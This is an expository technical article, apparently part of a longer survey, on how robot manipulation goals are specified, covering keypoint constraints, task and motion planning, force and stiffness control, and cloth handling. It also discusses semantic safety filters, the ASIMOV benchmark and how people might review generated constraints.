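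BEHAVIOR-1K extended BDDL to objects that don't exist yet, such as a pie that is still dough. A goal can require the pie to be on the table, although nobody could mark a keypoint on it in the first image.

True-or-false predicates lose information that keypoint constraints keep, such as how far a window is open. Li and colleagues note that in the earlier benchmark, opening a window by a crack could change it from "not open" to "open" and complete the activity. They now define "open" and "closed" separately, with a gap between them. A keypoint constraint can require the window to be open by 20 cm.

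The two kinds of statement work well together. Suppose every mug has to go on one of the shelves with its handle facing outwards. Let n be the horizontal direction out of the shelves, h the centre of a mug's handle and m the centre of its base. The goal is

for every mug, there is a shelf such that the mug is on the shelf and ⟨n, h − m⟩ > 0.

The logic covers any number of mugs and leaves the choice of shelf open, while the keypoints define "facing outwards". *Task and Motion Informed Trees (TMIT*)* (2022) allows such mixtures by defining a predicate as any true-or-false function of objects or robot parts, whether or not its meaning is geometric. It belongs to the field of task and motion planning (TAMP), which looks for a sequence of actions and the movements that carry them out. *FFRob* (2016) describes several ways of combining the search for actions with the search for movements, including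 a 2015 formulation by Toussaint that adds logic to a constrained optimization problem much like those used in keypoint methods.

According to NVIDIA, OWL-TAMP uses a VLM to turn an instruction such as "put the orange on the table" into constraints on the robot's actions. A TAMP system adds these to its own constraints and uses feedback from simulation to ensure that the plan is physically feasible. The planner still works out the steps, but nobody has to define a predicate in advance for every phrase a person might use.

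A planner can also recover from a bad sequence of steps. NVIDIA's cuTAMP takes an outline of actions, tests thousands of possible values for the positions and movements in parallel, and backtracks if none work. NVIDIA also reports that VLM-TAMP, which combines a VLM with a planner in another way, did better than either alone on kitchen tasks that required 30 to 50 actions. This suggests the combination helps with long tasks, where ReKep's fixed sequences had trouble.

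The drawback is that somebody still has to supply the symbols. *Optimal Constrained Task Planning as Mixed Integer Programming* argues that many TAMP systems need a symbol for each continuous constraint and can't plan for a goal that only a numerical objective can evaluate, such as "as close to the wall as possible."

A goal written in logic also can't distinguish a full teapot from an empty one in the same position if every predicate is a function of point positions. A predicate such as *filled(teapot)* can distinguish them, because its value doesn't depend only on position. In a simulator, a program can look up its value, but a real robot needs a sensor, such as a scale, or has to rely on its records. If the planner marks the teapot as filled whenever the robot has held it under the tap, an empty teapot will again satisfy the goal if the water is off.

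## Force, contact and material state

A keypoint goal for wiping a whiteboard can specify the eraser's position on the board and its path, but not how hard to press. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) explains that too little force leaves residue, while too much can make the eraser skip or damage the surface. Pushing in a plug, tightening a lid and holding an egg also require suitable force. Most attempts to add force to a goal rely on a robot arm's ability to behave like a spring.

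### Why the same target gives different forces

In impedance control, the software gives the arm a target position, and the arm pulls the gripper towards it with a force

F = K(x* − x),

where x* is the target, x is the gripper's actual position, and K is the stiffness in newtons per metre. Suppose the target for the eraser is 1 cm inside the whiteboard. The board stops the eraser at its surface, and the arm keeps pressing. At a stiffness of 500 N/m, it presses with 500 × 0.01 = 5 N. At 2500 N/m, it presses with 25 N. The target and the eraser's position are the same in both cases, so a keypoint constraint can't tell them apart.

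If the target is exactly on the surface, as the constraint "the eraser touches the board" would suggest, the arm doesn't press on the board, no matter how high its stiffness is set.

Stiffness also determines how much an error in the board's measured position matters. In this example, the arm should press with 5 N, and the measurement is wrong by 5 mm.

| Stiffness | Target depth for 5 N | Force if the board is 5 mm farther away | Force if it is 5 mm nearer |
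|---|---|---|---|
| 500 N/m | 10 mm | 2.5 N | 7.5 N |
| 2500 N/m | 2 mm | None | 17.5 N |

A soft arm is therefore safer for pressing, but worse for following a path. Under 3 N of friction, the eraser lags 6 mm behind its target at a stiffness of 500 N/m and 1.2 mm at 2500 N/m. The arm should be soft towards the board and stiff along it, so it needs a stiffness matrix, which can hold a different value for each direction of movement and rotation.

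Hybrid force-position control, which kPAM 2.0 used for wiping, regulates force perpendicular to the surface and position along it. In *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026), a wheeled-legged robot wiped a board with a commanded force of 15 N. In a representative trial, its typical position error along the board was 2.9 cm, which is acceptable for wiping but far too large for inserting a plug.

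The missing part of the wiping goal is ⟨n, F⟩ = 15 N, where n is the direction into the board and F is the force the eraser applies. This is as easy to read as a keypoint constraint, but its value depends on a force.

### Predicting stiffness or force

A vision-language-action model (VLA) normally outputs only movements. *ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds force readings to a VLA's inputs. The model succeeded in 60.5% of trials on five contact tasks, compared with 37.3% for a baseline built on the VLA π0. It can react to contact, but it still outputs a target pose and a gripper width, so it can change the force only by moving the target.

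*CompVLA* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2026) adds a second output network to π0. The first network predicts the gripper's motion, and the second uses that motion to predict a stiffness for each direction and a virtual displacement (how far to move the target into the surface).

The training labels come from demonstrations in which people operated the arm remotely while a wrist sensor recorded forces. For each moment, the software finds the direction of contact and assigns low stiffness along it and high stiffness along the two perpendicular directions. It then divides the recorded force by the low stiffness to get the displacement. For example, a force of 10 N and a stiffness of 500 N/m would give 2 cm. The trained model takes only camera images, the instruction and the robot's own state as input, so the robot can work without the force sensor.

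Kim, Ha and colleagues trained each model on 100 demonstrations per task and tested it in three runs of 20 trials.

| Task | π0 | ForceVLA | CompVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase letters from a whiteboard | 17.8% | 68.1% | 92.9% |
| Tip a box up on its edge | 31.7% | 45.0% | 73.3% |
| Press a button to dispense a cup | 45.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| Average | 31.5% | 54.4% | 67.1% |

These results probably overstate the advantage of predicting stiffness, because the other models were fixed at the highest stiffness available to CompVLA. Some of their failures came from pressing hard enough to trigger the arm's safety stop, which a softer fixed setting might have prevented. When Kim, Ha and colleagues fixed CompVLA's own stiffness for movement at 500 N/m, it tipped the box four times out of ten instead of seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

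Removing the virtual displacement cut the share of letters erased from 96% to 7%, a larger drop than from removing both of the second network's outputs (15.3% erased). The model had learned to be soft and rely on the displacement to press, so it barely pressed without it.

CompVLA did worst with the cup dispenser because it often missed the small button, a position error that applying the right force can't correct.

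In *ForceVLA2* (Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, 2026), each action the model outputs contains a change in the gripper's pose and a target force and torque. The model also receives a text description of the current stage of the task and estimates when to move to the next one. It was trained on 1,000 demonstrations of five tasks and succeeded in 66% of 100 trials, compared with 35% for ForceVLA, 31% for π0.5 and 18% for π0. Adding force readings to π0's inputs gave 17%. The largest gain was in assembling gears, where ForceVLA2 succeeded in 70% of trials and the next best model in 20%.

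In another test, the experimenters suddenly lowered the base under a bottle just as the robot was about to press it. ForceVLA2 followed the bottle down and finished pressing, while the other models kept tracking the bottle's position and lost contact.

Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues justify their design by noting that a pose has six numbers and that force and torque together have another six. If a robot commands only its pose, the environment determines the force and torque. They argue that commanding both brings the robot closer to controlling all twelve numbers. This argument goes too far, because a robot pressing an eraser against a rigid board can't independently choose how hard it presses and where the eraser stops. Hybrid control instead lets the robot choose the force in the directions where force matters and the position in the others.

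### Holding an egg

When a hand squeezes a rigid block harder, neither the block nor the fingers visibly move. A goal image therefore looks the same for a light grip and a firm one. *VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) solves this by drawing the desired force into the image.

One method states the goal as a picture of a successful grasp from a demonstration, with the background removed and an arrow drawn at each fingertip whose length is proportional to the desired force. Similar arrows on the live camera image show the current forces, which are derived from readings of the hand's motors. A VLA based on π0.5 compares the two images and moves the arm and fingers accordingly.

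For an egg, Lee and Lim chose 0.4 N per finger, with 0.12 N as a force that would let the egg slip and 1.0 N as one that would break it. The table shows how often the robot lifted each object without dropping or damaging it, in 20 trials per method.

| Current force | Desired force | Egg | Toothpaste tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Text | 35% | 5% |
| Arrows | Text | 40% | 20% |
| Arrows | Arrows | 70% | 80% |

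All three methods received the same desired force, so how the goal presents the force can matter as much as whether it includes one. Arrows may help because they show which finger each force belongs to. Drawing the force instead of giving it as text helped more when the robot moved pieces of bread with tongs (55%, against 20% with text), a task that required repeated changes in grip, than when it put a cup in place and poured from a bottle (70%, against 65%).

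In another task, the robot picks up a peg lying down. It grips with only 0.13 N per finger so that the peg slips and swings upright, then tightens its grip to 0.4 N and inserts the peg into a hole. A planner that assumed a rigid grasp could not plan this slip. VisForce completed the task in 8 of 20 trials, and the version with a text goal completed it in 4.

People chose all of these forces, and a person also has to tell the robot which stage of the task it is in. In *DeliGrasp*, Xie, Valentini and colleagues (2024) tried to get the numbers from a language model instead. The model estimates an object's mass m, friction coefficient μ and stiffness from a description of the object, and software turns these estimates into a grasp.

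The first two estimates determine the minimum grip. Two opposite fingers can hold an object if each presses with at least

mg / 2μ.

For a 60 g egg and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the grip force is about 0.6 N. (VisForce's figures aren't directly comparable because they are motor readings from a three-finger grip.) If the model estimates the coefficient as 0.25, the grip force doubles to 1.2 N. On 12 delicate or soft items, DeliGrasp did better than both conventional adaptive grasping and a language model that wrote the grasping code directly, so a reasonable guess about the physics was evidently useful even without measurements of the objects.

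### Force settings from a VLM

VLMs can also choose force settings for the arm. In *Unfettered Forceful Skill Acquisition with Physical Reasoning and Coordinate Frame Labeling*, Xie, Conway and colleagues (2025) draw coordinate axes on the camera image and ask a VLM for forces and torques instead of a path. Without training on the tasks, their robots succeeded in 51% of trials across four tasks: opening a lid, closing a lid, pushing a cup and pushing a chair.

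Other systems specify the spring's properties. In *OmniVIC* (2025), a VLM outputs three stiffness values and three damping values (damping resists speed, which keeps the arm from bouncing). The system retrieves similar past cases to help the VLM. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) also gets these settings from a pretrained VLM and adjusts them using measured forces. *GenerativeMPC* (2026) adds speed limits for a mobile robot with two arms.

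*Contact Harness* (2026) comes closest to stating a force limit alongside a geometric goal. Under its wiping prompt, a VLM agent should slide the tool parallel to the table, keep the contact force near a soft limit of 10 N, and aim beyond the surface so that the arm keeps pressing. During insertion, the agent may move up to 5 cm at a time before contact, but only 5 mm or 3° while it searches for the hole. Once the tool is touching a surface, a 5 mm step towards it can add as much as 2.5 N at a stiffness of 500 N/m, but 12.5 N at 2500 N/m, which would exceed the 10 N limit.

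People wrote the 10 N into that prompt. A VLM could add a similar limit to a ReKep-style goal as the path constraint

⟨n, F⟩ − 10 ≤ 0.

ReKep's functions would then need the measured force as another input. This constraint would be easy to check during the motion but harder to plan with, because the solver would have to predict the force before the tool touched anything. The spring formula can predict the force only if the surface's position is known to within a few millimetres.

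### Finding out how a part can move

Some tasks depend on which movements an object allows, and the path of a demonstrator's hand may not show this. A hand moving in a straight line could be pulling a drawer along its rails or sliding a box across a table, but only the box can also move sideways. People who know a task well also make as little contact as possible, so a recording of them may contain few forces that reveal these limits.

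*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Li and Brock, 2026) has the robot push an object to find out how its movement is constrained. The robot repeats the demonstrated motion, stops halfway and pushes sideways. The software classifies the object as running along a rail if the push is blocked, and as sliding on a flat surface if it isn't. For a circular path, the robot pushes towards or away from the centre, because a hinge blocks that movement and a flat surface doesn't. The robot also tries to start the next movement early, to find out whether an obstacle has to be cleared first.

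A manipulation task can be stated as a sequence of movements that each end when the contact changes. For a drawer with a latch handle, the robot turns the handle until it can pull the drawer open. A keypoint goal would have to specify the angle at which the latch releases, which differs between drawers and usually isn't visible from outside.

Li and Brock tested this with a puzzle in which a part has to pass several hidden pins. After one demonstration, the robot solved the original puzzle and two with different internal shapes in all 30 trials. A method that adapted the demonstrated path to the puzzle's position solved the original in nine of ten trials but never solved the other two. Four learned policies, each trained on 30 demonstrations, solved none of the puzzles.

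The robot opened a door lock with a key in all 20 trials, but failed in all 20 with a taller lock that looked different. After one human correction it succeeded in 15 of 20, and after a second in all 20. With four kinds of latch it succeeded in 39 of 40 trials, though people had to demonstrate the grasp again for each new latch. The tests also relied on textured stickers to help the camera, fixtures that couldn't move, and force and movement thresholds that people set in advance.

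### Cloth, peanuts and tea

Three keypoints can determine the position of every point on a rigid object, but on a shirt they determine only their own positions. For example, the ends of a hanger can be correctly placed at the shoulders while a sleeve is caught inside the collar.

The obvious remedy is to use more points. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Meets Dense*, use them mainly to keep track of a few important ones. They start with one demonstration of, say, putting a hanger into a shirt. A person marks how the two objects lie relative to each other at the end. The software finds pairs of points, one on each object, that are each other's nearest neighbours in that arrangement, and keeps three to six pairs. With rᵢ on the hanger and dᵢ on the shirt, the first cost is the average distance between the points in N pairs:

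(‖r₁ − d₁‖ + … + ‖r_N − d_N‖) / N.

A second cost term compares the orientation of the plane through three points on the hanger with that of the plane through the corresponding points on the shirt.

A network gives every point on the fabric a descriptor and is trained to keep that descriptor the same as the fabric folds. The software uses these dense descriptors to find the chosen points again during the motion and to find the corresponding points on another shirt.

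| | ReKep with human-chosen points | Dense matching only | *Sparse Meets Dense* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks | 58.5% | 54.9% | 73.5% |
| The same tasks on real robots | 19 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Hanger and shirt, new objects in simulation | 15.6% | 57.1% | 65.2% |

The largest difference is in the last row. ReKep succeeded in 60.9% of the main simulated trials with the hanger, but its success rate fell by about three-quarters on new objects. Zhu and colleagues attribute many of its errors to DINOv2 features, which change when the fabric deforms.

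Replacing the dense network with DINOv2 for tracking lowered success with the hanger from 71.4% to 56.4%, while using DINOv2 to choose the points lowered it to 20.1%. A few points can therefore be enough to guide the robot through a cloth task if they are well chosen and the software can keep tracking them, but they can't show whether the sleeve is caught.

Zhu and colleagues' method succeeded at scooping peanuts into a bag, one of four tasks, in 70.9% of simulated trials. They define success as aligning the relevant parts of the two objects. If they applied that definition here, the result doesn't show how many peanuts ended up in the bag. The goal for peanuts and tea is often an amount, which a scale measures more directly than a camera. KUDA's targets on a few points worked well for gathering coffee beans into a pile because that goal was a place.

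### State that a camera can't see

*Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* includes a test of hidden state in which a robot has to insert a key to the correct depth. The demonstrations used keys of different lengths that looked identical, so an image can't show how far to push, but the force rises when the key reaches the end of the lock.

Other hidden states need other checks, and each check can mislead.

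| Hidden state | Possible check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How full a teapot is | Weigh it with a force sensor at the wrist; 300 g of tea adds about 2.9 N | The robot has to lift the teapot and know its empty weight |
| How hot the coffee is | A thermal camera or a thermometer | The outside of an insulated mug stays cool |
| How fragile an object is | A language model's estimate, or a light squeeze | An eggshell feels firm until it cracks |
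| Whether a drawer is locked | A gentle pull | A fully open drawer doesn't move either |
| Whether a screw is tight | Measure the torque while turning it | A damaged thread can jam and feel tight |

A robot can't tell a locked drawer from a fully open one by force alone, because both resist being pulled. It also needs the drawer's position, which a keypoint provides.

Touch can also locate things that the camera can't see. In one of ForceVLA2's tasks, the robot searched a box of sand with its gripper to find a plate. ForceVLA2 succeeded in 7 of 20 trials, compared with 3 for ForceVLA and π0.5.

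A robot can sometimes estimate contact force without a force sensor. Under impedance control, if a gripper with a stiffness of 500 N/m stops 1 cm short of its target, it must be pressing with about 5 N. *FD-VLA* (2026) trains a model to estimate force from images and the robot's state, so the robot needs no force sensor during deployment. But the model can only use information already in those inputs, so it can't determine the weight of a teapot that the arm hasn't lifted.

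### How much the controller can absorb

Many everyday tasks don't need a goal that specifies force. kPAM's goal for putting shoes on a rack worked without one, because a shoe tolerates a wide range of grips and the rack supports it after the robot lets go. Predicting stiffness didn't help CompVLA with ordinary picking and placing either. It succeeded in 76.7% of trials, compared with 80% for π0.

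Li and Brock's results support this view even for tasks with a lot of contact. Their controller measures the force at the wrist, slows the arm as the force nears a limit, and backs off if the force exceeds it. In a test against a lock, it kept to force limits of 5 N and 10 N at stiffnesses from 500 to 2500 N/m, so nobody had to tune the stiffness to get the right force.

The controller can also compensate for a wrong geometric model. In the drawer task, the software incorrectly modeled the handle's rotation as straight-line motion. The arm yielded as the handle turned, and the robot opened both drawers in all 20 trials. With a coffee machine, Li and Brock deliberately gave the robot a rotation axis that was 20° off in direction and 10 cm off in position. The robot corrected the axis as it sensed the part moving, and succeeded in nine of ten trials. A robot that followed a precomputed path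 with the same error always failed.

A goal can contain only geometry and leave contact to the controller as long as one force limit suits every object. Li and Brock's usual limit of 5 N suits drawers and locks, but it is only half the target force for wiping in *Contact Harness*. It also applies to the arm's contact with its surroundings, not to the fingers' grip, so it wouldn't stop the hand from crushing an egg.

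## Safety, side effects and people's preferences

A set of constraints states what must hold and leaves the solver free to choose everything else. If no constraint covers an open laptop, for example, a robot can carry a cup of water over it and still meet the goal, as long as it grips the cup suitably and puts it in the right place.

Engineers usually supply some of the missing conditions outside the goal. In ReKep's prompt, Huang and colleagues tell GPT-4o that it doesn't need to consider collisions and should "focus on what is necessary to complete the task". The solver can add a collision cost. This is sensible, since hardly any household job requires knocking things over and nobody should have to rule that out in every goal. But general safety then depends on the conditions engineers add, which are incomplete.

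### What a collision check misses

ReKep's collision cost covers at most 30 sampled points on the gripper and the held object. It leaves out the rest of the arm, so an elbow could knock a glass off the counter without raising the cost. The path solver also skips the collision check within 5 cm of the start and target poses, because noisy measurements otherwise made its solutions unstable.

Most of this protection is missing when the robot handles cloth. Huang and colleagues switched off collision checking for every task with a deformable object, and in their prompt they advise GPT-4o against writing path constraints for such objects. One of these tasks was folding a blanket together with a person, so any protection for that person had to come from elsewhere, such as the arm's controller or the operator.

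Even a perfect collision check would miss harm that involves no collision. If the cup travels 30 cm above the laptop's keyboard, ReKep's collision cost is zero, because it applies only within 15 cm of an obstacle. The solver favours short paths, so the cup goes straight over. A path constraint could prevent this. With c and l as the horizontal positions of the cup and the laptop's centre, it would be

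0.30 − ‖c − l‖ ≤ 0,

which keeps the cup at least 30 cm to one side. The formula is easy, but somebody has to think of the laptop.

Handing over a knife is similar. A goal that brings the knife close to a person's hand is met whichever end comes first, and the collision cost is the same for the blade and the handle. Let b be the unit vector from the handle to the tip, and p the unit vector from the knife to the person. The inner product ⟨b, p⟩ is 1 when the blade points straight at the person and −1 when the handle does. Requiring ⟨b, p⟩ ≤ −0.87 keeps the handle pointing within about 30° of the person's direction.

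A VLM could write such conditions into the goal. *EmboAlign* lists obstacle avoidance and speed limits as examples of constraints its VLM should add. Its format can express obstacle avoidance but not a speed limit, because each constraint takes the keypoints' positions at a single moment.

### From common sense to a forbidden region

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) automatically generate rules about laptops and knives and enforce them with a safety filter. The filter is a program that takes commands from a source such as a person with a joystick or a learned policy, and changes them only as much as the rules require before they reach the robot's joints.

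First, software builds a 3D map of the scene from 50 to 200 images and labels each object. GPT-4o then answers three kinds of question about the object in the gripper:

- whether it is unsafe in a certain position relative to another object, such as a candle under a balloon (there are 12 such relations)
- whether the robot should approach another object with extra caution
- whether the robot may rotate it

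To turn "not above the laptop" into geometry, the software copies the laptop's 3D points, lifts the copy beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth closed shape around both sets. A function h is negative inside this shape, zero on its surface and positive outside. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

In one demonstration, α(h) was h² normally and h²/4 with extra caution. At h = 0.4, h may therefore fall by up to 0.16 per second, or 0.04 with extra caution. At h = 0, it may not fall at all, so a gripper that starts outside the forbidden region can approach it but not enter it. The filter runs 45 times a second and picks the joint speeds closest to the commanded ones that satisfy this limit on how fast h can fall.

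The table shows the share of time that the robot, under remote control, violated at least one constraint. Each method had five runs per row. The geometric filter prevents collisions but has no rules based on what the objects are.

| Nearby objects | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
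| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The middle column is good evidence that collision avoidance alone doesn't produce this kind of safety. The zeros in the last column are less informative, because Brunke and colleagues counted violations of rules that GPT-4o had written. If GPT-4o had left the laptop out of those rules, carrying water over it would not have counted as a violation.

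Brunke and colleagues tested the rules separately, on more than 50 constraints that people had judged correct. When GPT-4o answered one question at a time, it found 99% of these constraints, but only 60% of the ones it proposed were correct, and the rest were unnecessary. When asked for all the constraints at once, it found 78%, and only 29% of the ones it proposed were correct. The final prompt was adjusted until it did well enough on this same dataset, so the figures may overstate how well it works.

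Erring towards caution makes sense when a mistake could spill water on a laptop, though every unnecessary rule keeps the robot out of part of the workspace. The restrictions did not slow people down in a small user study in which they moved bottles by remote control. They completed 132 moves per hour with the filter and 120 without it, and they broke a constraint 5% of the time without it.

The rule against rotation is weaker than the others because it is only a penalty, which the solver can accept in order to reduce other penalties. The gripper's median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, but not zero. The rule is also meant to keep the gripper in the orientation it had at pick-up, so it wouldn't turn a knife away from someone if the blade pointed at them from the start.

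GPT-4o bases its answers on names such as "cup of water". That name includes the most important fact here, that the cup holds water, which is missing from the positions of points on the cup. But if the software mislabels the laptop as a tray, the name gives GPT-4o no basis for protecting it.

### Testing judgement about instructions

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) address a much wider range of rules in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They use the term "semantic safety" for common-sense conditions too numerous to list. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

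The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model recognizes undesirable instructions. Part of it starts from ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A VLM suggests a dangerous change, such as a small child standing next to the robot, and an image generator adds it. The VLM then writes situations and instructions for the edited picture. Another part turns reports from American hospital emergency departments into similar questions, using 338,265 injuries from 2023.

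The collection contains about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all for generating rules or training. The validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140.

The best score was 84.3%, which means the model's judgments still differed from people's on about one instruction in six. Its prompt included a "constitution", a list of rules that another model had generated from the dangerous situations in the training set. Generated rules led to better scores than human-written ones, such as Asimov's three laws, or no rules.

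These judgements are about sentences and don't cover how the robot moves. A model may correctly reject "point the knife at the child" and still approve "put the knife in the drawer", even if the blade would swing past the child's face on the way. Brunke and colleagues' filter checks the motion but covers far fewer kinds of harm. A robot would need both checks, and a mistake in either could hurt someone.

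Google DeepMind has continued this line of work. According to The Robot Report, a 2025 upgrade added video and new question types. In July 2026, it introduced ASIMOV-Agentic (Google DeepMind, 2026), which tests how a model that directs a robot coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. That rule is geometric because it depends on the distance to a person, and it doesn't require the model to predict what might go wrong. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover.

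### Whose mug it is

Some of Sermanet and colleagues' rules and examples translate into geometry much better than others.

| Rule | What geometry can state | What else the robot has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Don't swing the arm fast near people | A speed limit that depends on distance | Where the people are |
| Don't point a knife at anyone | The angle between the blade and each person's direction | That the object is a knife |
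| Don't serve peanuts to someone with an allergy | Nothing useful | What is in the food, and who is allergic |
| Respect other people's property | Which objects to stay away from | Who owns each object, and who may use it |
| Get consent before acting | Nothing useful | What the person agreed to |

Suppose someone asks a robot for a coffee, and two identical mugs stand next to the office coffee machine, one theirs and one a colleague's. The constraint that puts the spout over the mug's opening works equally well for both. If the two people traded mugs without moving them, no keypoint would move, so the value of any function of the keypoints would stay the same.

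If the robot shouldn't handle the colleague's mug, the software can easily drop the mug's keypoints from the candidates and treat the mug as an obstacle. It is harder to find out whether the robot may handle the mug, and to keep that information up to date. The colleague may have lent the mug for the day, or may not mind at all. A name on the mug would help, but a camera image doesn't show whether the colleague has given permission.

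A robot could ask people first, and one of the generated rules requires it to obtain consent before any action. Taken literally, this means the robot would have to ask before every grasp, and most people would soon switch it off. Somebody has to decide which actions require consent. Moving a plate probably doesn't, while throwing away a stack of papers probably does, even though both are ordinary pick-and-place tasks.

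Purpose raises the same problem. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of grasping a chainsaw to cut off a table's leg, which may be fine for a robot demolishing a wooden structure but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. The grasp point and path could be the same in both cases.

### Eight garments

Unlike ownership, people's preferences can often be expressed geometrically, but the robot has no information about them. Huang and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested folding on eight types of garment.

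They measured planning and execution separately. For each garment, GPT-4o wrote ten plans, and the researchers judged them by hand. The robot then made ten attempts at each garment using plans that had passed. An attempt succeeded if the garment ended up at half its original area or less, the same limit that the plans had to meet. Huang and colleagues give these results in the first version of their paper:

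| Garment | Good plans | Successful folds, given a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Shirt | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Hoodie | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Vest | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Dress | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Trousers | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Shorts | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Scarf | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average | 52.5% | 73.8% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a new plan is good and the robot then carries it out. This chance ranges from about 20% for the shirt and the dress to 63% for the shorts, and averages 40%. Planning succeeded less often than execution for most of the garments, although ten attempts each are too few for a finer ranking.

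Robots have become better at folding since then. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) reports a 90% success rate for a two-armed robot trained to fold cloth, though this robot isn't directly comparable with one that works from a general prompt. In *CLASP*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2025) also use keypoints with fixed meanings for clothes, and aim to cover other tasks such as hanging them up.

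People can disagree about what a good fold is, however well the robot executes it. Huang and colleagues note that GPT-4o sometimes left out steps the operator expected, but that folding is an open-ended problem that often depends on preference. Their own preferences may have influenced the results, since the prompt describes folding a jacket by bringing the sleeves to the centre and then the neck to the bottom, and ReKep's plan for the sweater follows the same pattern.

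Suppose a robot folds a dress shirt whose body is 75 cm long and 50 cm wide. It folds in the sleeves and brings the collar down to the hem, so the shirt now measures 37.5 by 50 cm. The trial counts as a success because the folded shirt covers no more than half its original area. But the shirt doesn't fit in the owner's drawer, which is 30 cm deep, and it has a crease across the chest when the owner needs to wear it to a wedding.

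The instruction "fold the shirt" doesn't convey that someone wants the shirt to fit in a narrow drawer or to have no crease in a particular place. They could state both preferences with keypoints. To fit the drawer, the folded shirt's edges must be less than 30 cm apart in one direction. To prevent the crease, a point above its location and a point below it must stay as far apart as they are on the flat shirt. The person could also fold one shirt themselves and let software infer the rules, but it might also learn an accidental detail of that fold.

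Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that people differ about what is desirable, and they settle disputed labels by a vote. This works well for a stove left on in an empty kitchen but badly for folding shirts. If most people fold their shirts in half, a robot that follows the majority will keep creasing the shirts of someone who prefers them folded another way.

### Reading the constraints before the robot moves

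A user can in principle read the constraints and change any that are wrong for her before the robot acts. A learned policy doesn't allow this, because its weights contain no written constraints to read or edit. Sermanet and colleagues make a similar case for written constitutions, which they want people to review carefully and adapt before use.

In ReKep's main tests, human-written constraints raised the success rate by about 24 percentage points over GPT-4o's. A reader who found and fixed every mistake in GPT-4o's constraints might gain about as much, so this is a rough upper limit on the benefit of checking them.

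It is much less certain that ordinary users would find the mistakes. Huang and colleagues traced ReKep's failures to individual modules, which they credit to the system's interpretability. But they had built the system and already knew which trials had failed. A householder who reads the code before the robot acts has neither advantage. She also has to match `keypoints[7]` to a small number in a crowded picture, and a function's description may not match what the function does, as with the constraint that was supposed to keep the teapot upright.

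Missing rules are harder to find than wrong ones because a reviewer has no text to check. Brunke and colleagues also ran their filter in a scene with 17 objects. With 12 possible relations per object, a single held object requires 204 yes-or-no answers about position. A person could skim the few dozen relations marked unsafe, but a dangerous omission would be among the rest. One of Sermanet and colleagues' constitutions has 306 lines, and few people would read it closely enough to notice that it lacks a rule about, say, hearing aids.

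A direct test would be to plant errors in sets of constraints, making some constraints wrong and leaving others out, and count how many of the errors people find before the robot moves. The test should include goal images for comparison, because constraints aren't always easier to check. A picture of the goal can't show that the cup will pass over the laptop on its way to the shelf. But the shirt's owner would immediately spot the crease in a picture of the planned fold, and might well miss it in a list of distances between points.
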